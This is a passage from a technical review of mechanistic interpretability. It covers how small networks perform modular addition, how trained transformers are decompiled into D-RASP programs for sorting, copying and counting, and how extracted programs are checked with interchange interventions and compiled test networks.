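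Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in varying proportions to find out what determines whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks still used the pizza algorithm at higher proportions of learned attention. At a width of 1,024, one did so with fully learned attention, after several tries.

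Many networks met neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. But their test for circles requires the main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail it and still add by trigonometry.

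### How the MLP doubles the angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in networks with constant attention. Each neuron mostly handles one frequency w and has its own phase φ, an offset that determines which angles activate it. The neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), up to a scale and sign that depend on a − b. It adds this value to the score of each answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ), where the phase is twice the input phase.

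The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The neurons approximate the integral over a full turn, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve. In the main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this error that is computable from the weights without trying every input pair. The bounds were 48% to 70%, at least about ten times the actual errors. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. The integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

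They also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the main network's final scores and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the network had constant attention. The neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave favours the right answer most when the pizza factor is close to zero, so it compensates where the pizza algorithm is weak and makes the final scores resemble the clock's. Someone who judged the network by its scores alone would choose the wrong algorithm.

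### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

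A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. In the table of clock scores for p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 appears in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and the method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

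They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for p = 113 to give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% lower than the right one. For a modulus 10,000 times larger, twelve are enough.

Their experiments covered transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves usually left the networks' accuracy perfect. Plain MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding did not follow the logarithmic rule and used about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number.

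*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same two lead authors, goes further and concludes that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". It reanalyses a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. If a clock network added the angles before the MLP, the values entering its neurons should form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce.

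The disc is strong evidence that the two networks start the computation in the same way, but it doesn't by itself explain why they behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle. The doubled frequencies that Yip and colleagues found can't explain that difference either, because keeping a single circle removes them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the older account, describing trigonometric identities as the algorithm recovered from these networks.

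McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract method to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. An extracted program has to be one specific implementation, so the clock and the pizza remain different programs even if they share that method.

### Formulas and proofs from 2026

Two papers give explicit weights for networks that add modulo p. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), each hidden neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), applies ReLU, and adds the result, multiplied by cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), to the score of each answer c. With random phases, the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. When both input phases equal φ, the output phase is 2φ, the pattern Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for networks built from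 cosine waves, square waves or both.

These theorems show that networks of this form work if they are wide enough, but not that a particular trained network has this form. People also wrote the formulas. The error bound from Yip and colleagues is closer to automatic, since a computer can calculate it from trained weights, but only because people had already found the integral.

Proofs about trained networks have gone further on ordinary addition than on modular addition. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites a repository that uses the theorem prover Lean to prove that a trained recurrent adder is correct for inputs of every length. The repository isn't peer reviewed, and AI agents wrote and reviewed its proofs. Training supplied the correct carry at every step, and a version trained without this help has not been proven correct. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026),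 proof and verification methods still work only on small models.

### What would count as the extracted program?

Suppose an extractor receives the network that Nanda and colleagues trained, and that the network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. The extractor could return a table with one answer for each pair. It could return `(a + b) % 113`. Or it could return the clock procedure:

```
from math import cos, sin, pi

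def add_mod(a, b, p=113, ks=(14, 35, 41, 42, 52)):
    scores = [0] * p
    for k in ks:
        w = 2 * pi * k / p
        x = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        for c in range(p):
            scores[c] += x * cos(w*c) + y * sin(w*c)
    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

All three have a task accuracy and a match accuracy of 100%. A program that used the exact pizza formula would too, because its extra factor is never exactly zero when p is an odd prime. More testing can't distinguish them because the tests already cover every input.

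Length doesn't settle the matter either. The one-line expression is by far the shortest, and even the table is much smaller than the network, which has over 200,000 weights. If the aim is to replace the network with something simpler, the one-line expression is the best choice.

The clock procedure predicts which frequencies appear in the network's weights, how the scores of wrong answers compare, and which edits will damage the network. The table and the one-line expression predict none of this because they contain no scores or frequencies. Nothing in them corresponds to removing frequency 14, for example. Researchers call a program faithful if it reproduces both the network's answers and how the network computes them, so only the clock procedure could qualify here.

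Even that procedure is faithful only down to a certain level. It weights all five frequencies equally and multiplies numbers directly, whereas the network uses hundreds of ReLU neurons. Replacing the inner lines with `cos(w * (a + b - c))` would give the same scores but make the program less faithful still, because it would then add a and b as ordinary integers, which the network never does.

A table is sometimes the right description, because some networks do memorise. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how much their network's performance depended on the five frequencies. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. The trigonometric procedure then gradually took over until about epoch 9,400, and most of the memorised solution had gone by epoch 14,000. The network's answers to the training pairs stayed correct while its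 mechanism changed, so a table of those answers would fit equally well before and after.

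## Which programs come out of ordinary transformers trained to sort, copy and count?

Small transformers that stay correct on long inputs usually follow short, familiar procedures, including the sorting and copying rules described earlier. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for eight of 11 algorithmic tasks and nine of 17 formal languages.

Their networks are ordinary GPT-2-style transformers, with no changes to make them readable. Earlier attempts to recover RASP code mostly used networks that Tracr had compiled from RASP.

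### Rewriting the network as D-RASP

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the symbol at each position and the position itself. Both are one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the symbol or position. The program then uses the three RASP operations, here called `select`, `aggregate` and `element_wise_op`. In D-RASP, `select` gives every pair of positions a score from a table called `op`, and `aggregate` turns these scores into softmax weights. A fourth operation, `project`, uses a table to turn a variable into a score for each possible output token.

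The last line adds up the scores. It then applies softmax if the task has one right answer, or a sigmoid if the task requires a separate yes or no for each possible next symbol.

A transformer can be rewritten in this form because the vector at each position is a running sum. It starts as

y = E·token + P·pos

where E holds the learned vector for each token and P the learned vector for each position. Every attention head and MLP then adds its output. A head in the first layer scores how much position i should read from position j by computing y_iᵀQᵀK y_j, where Q and K are learned matrices. Substituting the sum for y gives four terms, one of which is

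token_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token_j

The product in brackets is a table with one row and one column for each token, and it becomes the `op` of a `select` line. The other three terms compare token with position, position with token, and position with position. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the token table has 26 rows and columns, plus a few for special markers, whether the network's vectors have 16 numbers or 256. The table is therefore much easier to read than the original weights.

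Layer normalization prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. Before each attention step and each MLP, the network subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), whereas a linear map would double its output when its input doubled. Because of the division, the effect of the token depends on everything else in the vector.

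Huang and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with a learned constant wherever it occurs. They consider the replacement successful if the modified network matches the original on at least 90% of inputs. The translation into D-RASP is exact for the modified network, but not necessarily for the original.

### From 16 million lines to three

For a transformer with one layer and one head, the full program has 13 lines. Larger networks give far longer programs because D-RASP keeps a separate variable for every route that information can take. In a layer with four heads, each variable can pass through unchanged or through any one of the heads. This makes five variables, and the MLP adds a transformed version of each, so the number of variables grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each `select` line compares a pair of variables, so the fourth layer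 alone needs about 16 million `select` lines.

Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent symbol in a string, one with a single layer and one with four layers, both with four heads per layer. The full translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. Pruning reduces both to equivalent three-line programs.

To prune a network, they give each connection between its parts a switch. Turning the switch off replaces the signal with a constant vector that is the same for every input and position, so the connection no longer carries any information about the input. An optimizer then sets the switches and constants to minimize

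difference from the original outputs + λ × number of connections kept

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

They first prune the connections between whole heads and MLPs. Each connection stands for many lines, so they never write out all 16 million. They then prune individual routes through the remaining parts, and finally the separate comparisons inside each head.

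The result depends little on the pruning settings. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run with a match accuracy above 90% gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, each run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published version. On the project page for *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, readers can switch between shorter and longer programs for the same network.

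### Replacing learned tables with simple rules

A three-line program can still contain large tables of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with a simple rule from a small library. In `select`, for example, `k==q` matches equal values and `k==q-1` picks the position just before the current one. The library for MLPs includes a "harden" operation, which puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 everywhere else. They accept a rule for a table if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning.

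If no rule fits, the method simplifies the table by pushing its entries toward zero and whole numbers. For an MLP without a matching rule, it shows sample inputs with the outputs they promote, and a person has to work out the pattern.

In the published programs, library rules replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The method finds a program's structure automatically, but people still explained much of what the lines do.

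The replacements also lowered accuracy in a few cases, although average match accuracy across the decompiled networks rose from 93% after the first round of pruning to 95% at the end. One counting program fell from 94% to 86% when rules replaced its learned parts, and one program for interleaved majority fell from 92% to 80%. Both count as successes because their pruned versions passed the 90% threshold, although the more readable versions did not.

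### The most frequent symbol

The program for the most frequent symbol is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means no `select` operation is left, so every position gets equal weight. Averaging the one-hot vectors gives each symbol's share of the positions. For the word "banana", the network's input is a start marker, six letters and a separator. At the separator, the shares are 3/8 for `a`, 2/8 for `n`, and 1/8 each for `b` and the two markers. The second line uses the letters' shares as their scores and ignores the markers, so the answer is `a`.

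Majority, the binary version of the task, gives essentially the same program. Fractions caused MIPS to fail on majority, but they aren't an obstacle here because averages are ordinary variables in D-RASP.

A harder version interleaves three binary strings, and the transformer must output the majority bit of each. The better of the two extracted programs has seven lines. It uses each position's remainder after division by 3 to average over one string at a time, then writes the three answers in turn.

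### Copying

Copying a string without repeated tokens takes two attention steps. In the first, each position receives the token just before it. For the input 7 2 5, this gives:

| Token | 7 | 2 | 5 | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | Start marker | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The second step looks up the current token in the bottom row and retrieves the token above it. After writing 7, the network finds 7 in the bottom row and retrieves 2. From 2 it retrieves 5. At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first token, and after the final 5, a constant bonus for the end marker stops the copying. Interpretability researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head. The program still matched the network on 94% of inputs after library rules replaced every learned part.

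To copy 7 2 5 backwards, the network must write 5 2 7, so it looks up the token that came before the current one. But after it has written 5 2, the current token, 2, appears twice. The 2 in the input comes after 7, which is the right answer, while the 2 in the output comes after 5, which the network has already written. The extracted program avoids confusing the two by storing the separator, instead of the previous token, at every position in the output.

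Another task allows repeated tokens as long as no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, so the network has to match the last two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from the same network at different points in its training. In the earlier program, one `select` line matches the current token and another matches the token before it. The program adds their scores, so the position where both match gets the highest total.

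The later program combines the current token and the two before it into a single variable, which has 16³ = 4,096 entries because the task uses 16 symbols, and then matches pairs in one step. The network was almost perfect at both points, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the change in mechanism. The earlier program is simpler and matched its network on 99% of inputs, compared with 91% for the later one.

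### Sorting and counting up

The program for sorting a list of different numbers is:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Here `(a)` is a learned table that gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. On the input 8 3 6, the program works as follows:

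| Current token | Larger numbers in the input | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | – (it picks the smallest number) | 3 |
| 3 | 6, 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | None | End marker |

At 3, most of the attention weight goes to 6, but some goes to 8. The element-wise operation turns this mixture into a clear choice of 6. At 8, no number is larger, so the weight spreads over many positions, and the same operation turns this spread into the end marker.

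Neither the learned table nor the element-wise operation matched anything in the library. The table has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, and people worked out its rule from a heatmap. The program agreed with the network on 95% of inputs after pruning and 90% after simplification, so the rule might not describe what the network does on the remaining inputs.

For counting up, the main step is a `project` line that uses a table to map every number to the next one. The other lines find the first number to write and decide when to stop. In one extracted program, two attention heads do almost the same job. Both have imperfect patterns, and Huang and colleagues suggest that each head makes up for the other's gaps. A faithful program has to include both heads, even though a programmer would write the step only once.

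### Brackets up to depth 4

For the bracket language D_4, the network predicts which symbols may come next. Its program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of a (an opening bracket), b (a closing bracket) and the start marker. Averaging gives only the depth divided by the length. The start marker always occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length, and the network can use that share as a unit for measuring depth.

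| String so far | Share of a minus share of b | Share of the start marker | Depth | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | a, b |
| ab | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | a, end |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4 | b |
| aaaab | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 | a, b |

The element-wise operation allows an *a* if the difference in shares is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows a *b* if the difference is above zero, and the end of the string if the difference is zero. Huang and colleagues worked out these conditions from sample inputs because no library rule fitted the operation.

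Unlike the textbook machine for D_4, which has six states, this program has no states and doesn't use the order of the symbols. After the invalid string ba, the shares are the same as after ab, so the program would allow the string to end. This causes no error if every step is checked, because the program never allows a b at the start.

The programs for depths 2 and 12 are longer variants that give a and b unequal weights. The method failed for depth 3. The depth-4 program is simpler, but depth 4 isn't necessarily easier to learn. The four networks differ in size, and each language has only one, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the language from those of the network.

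### Which networks gave a program

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads per layer, and vectors of 16, 64 or 256 numbers. They tried each of these with two learning rates and two dropout settings, for a total of 108 combinations. They trained on inputs of length up to 50, tested on lengths up to 150, and kept the network that did best on long inputs. They also varied the position labels during training so that the network would learn all the labels it needed for longer inputs.

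The table shows the best network for each algorithmic task.

| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | Yes |
| Binary majority | 100% | Yes |
| Interleaved majority | 97.9% | Yes |
| Sorting | 100% | Yes |
| Counting up | 99.3% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 99.6% | Yes |
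| Copying, no repeated pairs | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copying two symbols with repeats | 0% | No |
| Parity | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 0% | No |

The addition network got only half the inputs right even at the lengths used in training, so there was no correct adder to extract.

Huang and colleagues also tried the method on less successful networks and on copies saved during training. Including the networks in the table, there were 31 cases. The method produced a program for all 13 that scored at least 90% on the longest inputs and for none of the other 18. One of these 18 was a partly trained copying network that scored 99.9% at training lengths, 99.2% at lengths 51 to 100 and 81% at the longest lengths. The method produced the induction program from the same network after training finished.

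This network was already so accurate that it probably had some copying procedure. Huang and colleagues conclude only that layer normalization played an important role until the end of training. The checkpoints therefore can't show how the induction program formed.

The results for formal languages are less tidy:

| Result | Languages |
|---|---|
| Correct on long strings, program extracted | Tomita 1, 2 and 7; D_2, D_4 and D_12; (aa)\*; aa\*bb\*cc\*dd\*ee\*; {a,b}\*d{b,c}\* |
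| Correct on long strings, no program extracted | Tomita 4; D_3; (aaaa)\*; (abab)\*; {0,1,2}\*02\* |
| Below 90% on the longest strings, no program extracted | Tomita 3, 5 and 6 |

Three of the nine successes are close to trivial. The networks receive only valid strings, so for Tomita 1 the next symbol can always be either a 1 or the end of the string, and the program is a single constant. Tomita 2 and aa\*bb\*cc\*dd\*ee\* need only a table of which symbols can follow the current one.

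The program for (aa)\*, which accepts strings of a's of even length, finds the position of the start marker and compares it with the current position. An MLP then determines whether the distance is even. No library rule fitted this MLP, so the step that solves the task remains a learned function that people have checked on examples. The program also depends on position labels with a fixed range, so it can't be applied to arbitrarily long strings, unlike the two-state machine for the same language.

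All five networks in the middle row scored 100% at every length tested, yet the method failed on them because they still needed the original layer normalization. Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Between lengths 51 and 150, (aaaa)\* and (abab)\* have only 25 strings each. For {0,1,2}\*02\*, Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings were too easy. The Tomita 4 score is harder to discount this way, because that language has a huge number of long strings.

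The Tomita 3 network scored 88.3% on the longest strings, so it only just counts as a failure to generalize. At least some experiments have extracted the correct machine from RNNs for each of the three languages in the bottom row, so these languages aren't hard to extract in general.

### Ten networks for each task

Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, keeping the network design fixed. In the table, a network counts as generalizing if it scored above 90% at lengths 101 to 150.

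| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Binary majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interleaved majority | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 gave a program, but they can't be the same 56. At least three networks generalized without giving a program, all trained to copy strings without repeated pairs. At least three others gave a program without generalizing, two trained on interleaved majority and one on copying backwards. A network can give a program without generalizing because the program can reproduce the network's mistakes, and because match accuracy covers all lengths up to 150 while the generalization test covers only the longest.

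The last two rows also show that the results depend heavily on which network is chosen. The published counting network of this design scored 94.8% on the longest inputs, but only one of the ten seeds passed 90%. The published network for interleaved majority scored 91.7%, and none of the ten seeds did as well. All eight tasks were decompiled using the best networks from a large search, so someone who trained a single network might get no program at all.

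When the method worked, it often gave the same or similar programs for networks trained with different seeds. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of connections after pruning but gave only one program, because a D-RASP program doesn't depend on which head or layer performs each step. For sorting, networks with the same connections learned very similar tables, with an average correlation of 0.96, but for copying backwards the correlation was only 0.67. No other group appears to have published a replication yet, so these comparisons across seeds are the main evidence that the results are repeatable.

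### Extraction at training lengths only

A network that fails on long inputs may behave erratically on them, and an extracted program has to reproduce this behavior to match the network. That could hide a simple procedure that works on short inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that scored at least 99.4% at training lengths but failed on the longest inputs, where five scored 0% and the other scored 50.8%. They repeated the extraction using only inputs of length up to 50.

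Three of the six networks now gave programs, but these programs no longer match the networks on longer inputs, so they don't explain why the networks fail there. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero after a constant replaced the division in layer normalization, even though the networks themselves were almost perfect at these lengths.

Huang and colleagues regard such failures as a finding about transformers, reasoning that a network that doesn't generalize probably has no short program to extract. In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they limit the method to networks that generalize and whose layer normalization can be made linear. But the Tomita 4 and depth-3 networks generalized perfectly within the tested range, and the method still extracted no program from them. A failed extraction could therefore mean either that the network has no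 simple procedure or that its procedure relies on layer normalization, and the method can't distinguish the two.

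## How can one check that an extracted program is the one the network runs?

Many programs compute the same function, so a program that gives the same answers as a network may still use a different procedure. The strictest check available is to change a value inside the network, make the matching change in the program, and compare the outputs. This rules out many wrong programs, but more than one program can still pass. Researchers therefore also test extractors on networks compiled from known programs, or train networks in a form that is easier to read.

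### What each check can miss

The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program solves the task | The network's mistakes | A machine was right on every Tomita 4 string of length 200, but its network was right on fewer than 1% |
| The program gives the network's answers on ordinary test inputs | Rare inputs on which the two differ | The correct machine for strings with digits in order matched an LSTM on 22,000 strings, but the LSTM also accepted "aca11" |
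| The two agree on longer inputs and on inputs chosen to expose differences | A different procedure with the same answers | `(a + b) % 113` and the clock procedure agree on all 12,769 inputs |
| The two still agree after matching changes inside both | Other programs that also pass | Small networks that compute exclusive or |

This order assumes that the inputs are comparable. A program could pass every internal test on short strings and still fail on long ones, so researchers need long test inputs as well.

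Changing matching values also requires knowing which part of the network holds each variable. The programs that Huang and colleagues extract include this information, because each line corresponds to particular heads or MLPs. A machine that L\* learns from a network's outputs doesn't include it, so someone must first work out which hidden vectors represent each state.

A network with two hidden neurons shows what the internal test adds. It computes the exclusive or of two bits, a and b:

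h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − ½), output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose an extractor returns "(a or b) and not (a and b)". This program has two inner values, "a or b" and "a and b", and either neuron, h₁ or h₂, could hold either one. h₁ is "a or b" if values above 0.5 count as 1, and "a and b" if only values above 1.5 do. The same is true of h₂ with different cut-offs. Reading A takes h₁ as the "or" and h₂ as the "and", while reading B swaps them. Both readings fit all four inputs.

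One can test the two readings by running the network on 11 and copying its value of h₁, which is 2, into a run on 00, where h₂ is 0. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The network's output becomes 6, which counts as 1 if the cutoff is ½. Under reading A, the swap sets "or" to 1 and leaves "and" at 0, so the program also outputs 1. Under reading B, it sets "and" to 1 and leaves "or" at 0, so the program outputs 0. Reading A agrees with the network on every possible swap of a single neuron, while reading B fails whenever the two inputs have different numbers of ones.

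### When several explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests always leave just one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive or. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which is small enough for a computer to list every possible sub-network. They searched for explanations in two ways that match the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability.

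One strategy, used by Méloux and colleagues, starts with the network. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed exclusive or (XOR) perfectly. For each sub-network, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its values on the test data. They found 45,543 labelings in total, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

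The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for it in the network. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas that compute exclusive or (XOR) from "and", "or" and "not". Méloux and colleagues tried two of them, searching for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values and pass every interchange intervention. Both formulas passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

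Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and counted the explanations that each search found. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of a formula, and none had exactly one labelled sub-network.

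These totals overstate the problem for program extraction. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations, but someone who only wants the program can ignore the formula's location, as D-RASP does. The two formulas that passed every swap are a more serious problem, because no further swap of the same kind can show which one the network runs.

Exclusive or is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. It has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so a candidate explanation is tested on few cases. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A sorting program has to match the network on far more inputs, which probably rules out more alternatives, but the experiments don't include sequence tasks. Méloux and colleagues did train one larger network to tell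 handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

The least demanding reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. A program may be good enough for the purpose at hand if it predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to changes. They point to an earlier dispute about interventions that activate "dormant pathways", parts of a network that normally do nothing. The swap in the example above produces h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, a combination that never occurs on a real input. Critics said that such swaps can misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control the network's behavior.

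One way to get a single answer is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it would reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra neuron. In their experiments, simplicity also didn't narrow the choice to one explanation.

A more promising reply is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts that the extracted program leaves out. Each of the 85 sub-networks works with the rest of the network removed, but this doesn't show which ones the full network depends on. Damaging one sub-network and leaving the rest of the network intact would help show this. Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their account of modular addition.

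### What attention patterns can hide

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether one can skip these tests and read a transformer's algorithm from its attention weights, which are easy to plot. The task was nested brackets with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to imitate a stack, with most of the weight on the last bracket still open.

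Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings shorter than 28 symbols, then tested whether they could predict the correct closing bracket. All the networks scored at least 97%, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. The patterns also varied greatly between networks with different random starting weights. Across 40 random starts, the second-layer patterns of two networks differed on one test string by an average of 2.20 with position labels and 2.27 without them, measured as the sum of squared differences. Purely random patterns differ by 2.85.

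The mathematics explains why so many patterns work. Suppose the first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. In the string "([]", the inner pair does not affect what should come next, so its two contributions to the second layer must cancel, leaving only the contribution of the open round bracket. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that, under mild assumptions, any such two-layer transformer that is optimal at every length must meet it.

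The proof works by adding more and more matched pairs of brackets to a string. If each pair leaves a small remainder r, then n pairs turn the original sum v into v + nr. Layer normalization rescales this sum to a fixed length, so when n is large, v contributes almost nothing to the result. But v contains the information about which bracket is still open, so the network can stay correct at every length only if r is zero.

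The balance condition allows many attention patterns, including equal attention to every earlier position if the values of matching brackets cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can handle bracket strings of any length. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, the networks scored above 99%. A plot of those attention weights would show no pattern, even though the networks had learned the task.

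Looking at a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that, for any one chosen matrix, deleting weights from one large random transformer can approximate two quite different networks that share that matrix.

They limit their criticism to "myopic" methods, which examine a single head or matrix by itself, and say it doesn't contradict work that analyses whole circuits. Their results support this distinction, because at a higher level all the networks that meet the balance condition cancel matched pairs and read what remains. An extractor that follows information through the whole network could find this shared procedure. Huang and colleagues did something similar for D_4, whose program also gives every position equal weight.

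The attention patterns varied much less, with an average difference of 0.24, when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth. Much of the variety in the other networks may therefore come from the many ways the first layer can encode its information.

Despite their 97% scores, many of the networks did much worse on longer strings of 400 to 500 symbols. The more a network violated the balance condition, the worse it tended to do. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing the output when nested, matched brackets preceded the string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. A program offered as a description of a network trained without the penalty should reproduce that network's failures at these lengths, which the ideal stack algorithm would not do.

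### Testing on networks with known programs

Researchers can check an extractor more directly if they already know the program. The RASP compiler *Tracr* provides such cases. One example computes the share of symbols so far that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x a c x, the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler lists every value that each variable can take, then builds the program's parts separately. An MLP computes the first line, and an attention head computes the other two. The compiler then arranges the parts in layers and gives each variable its own place in the vector that passes between layers. A person can label all 14 numbers in this example's vector, because twelve hold the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

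Trained networks, by contrast, tend to spread a variable over many numbers and reuse the same numbers for several variables. The compiled networks also have no layer normalization, the part of ordinary transformers that most often stopped Huang and colleagues from extracting a program. An extractor that fails on a compiled network has a serious problem, but success is much weaker evidence about how it will perform on trained networks. *Tracr* describes such tests as "a minimum bar".

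A compression experiment in the same paper shows how easily the known program can stop being a correct description of the network. The researchers trained one matrix to compress the vector between layers into fewer numbers and left all other weights unchanged. The training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original at every layer and in its final output. For the program above, 6 numbers were enough instead of 14.

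A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal vectors had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original stores each token's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed network seems to store it as one number. Someone who graded an extractor against the original RASP code might therefore mark a correct description of the compressed network as wrong.

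Writing many RASP programs by hand takes a long time, so *TracrBench* uses language models to generate more of them for testing interpretability methods.

Known programs are also useful for testing the checks themselves. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network may have several valid explanations and ask only whether two networks run the same program, which is easier than identifying it. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each program as a transformer, then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues (2024) to make 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights but the same program. All 600 networks scored at least 96%.

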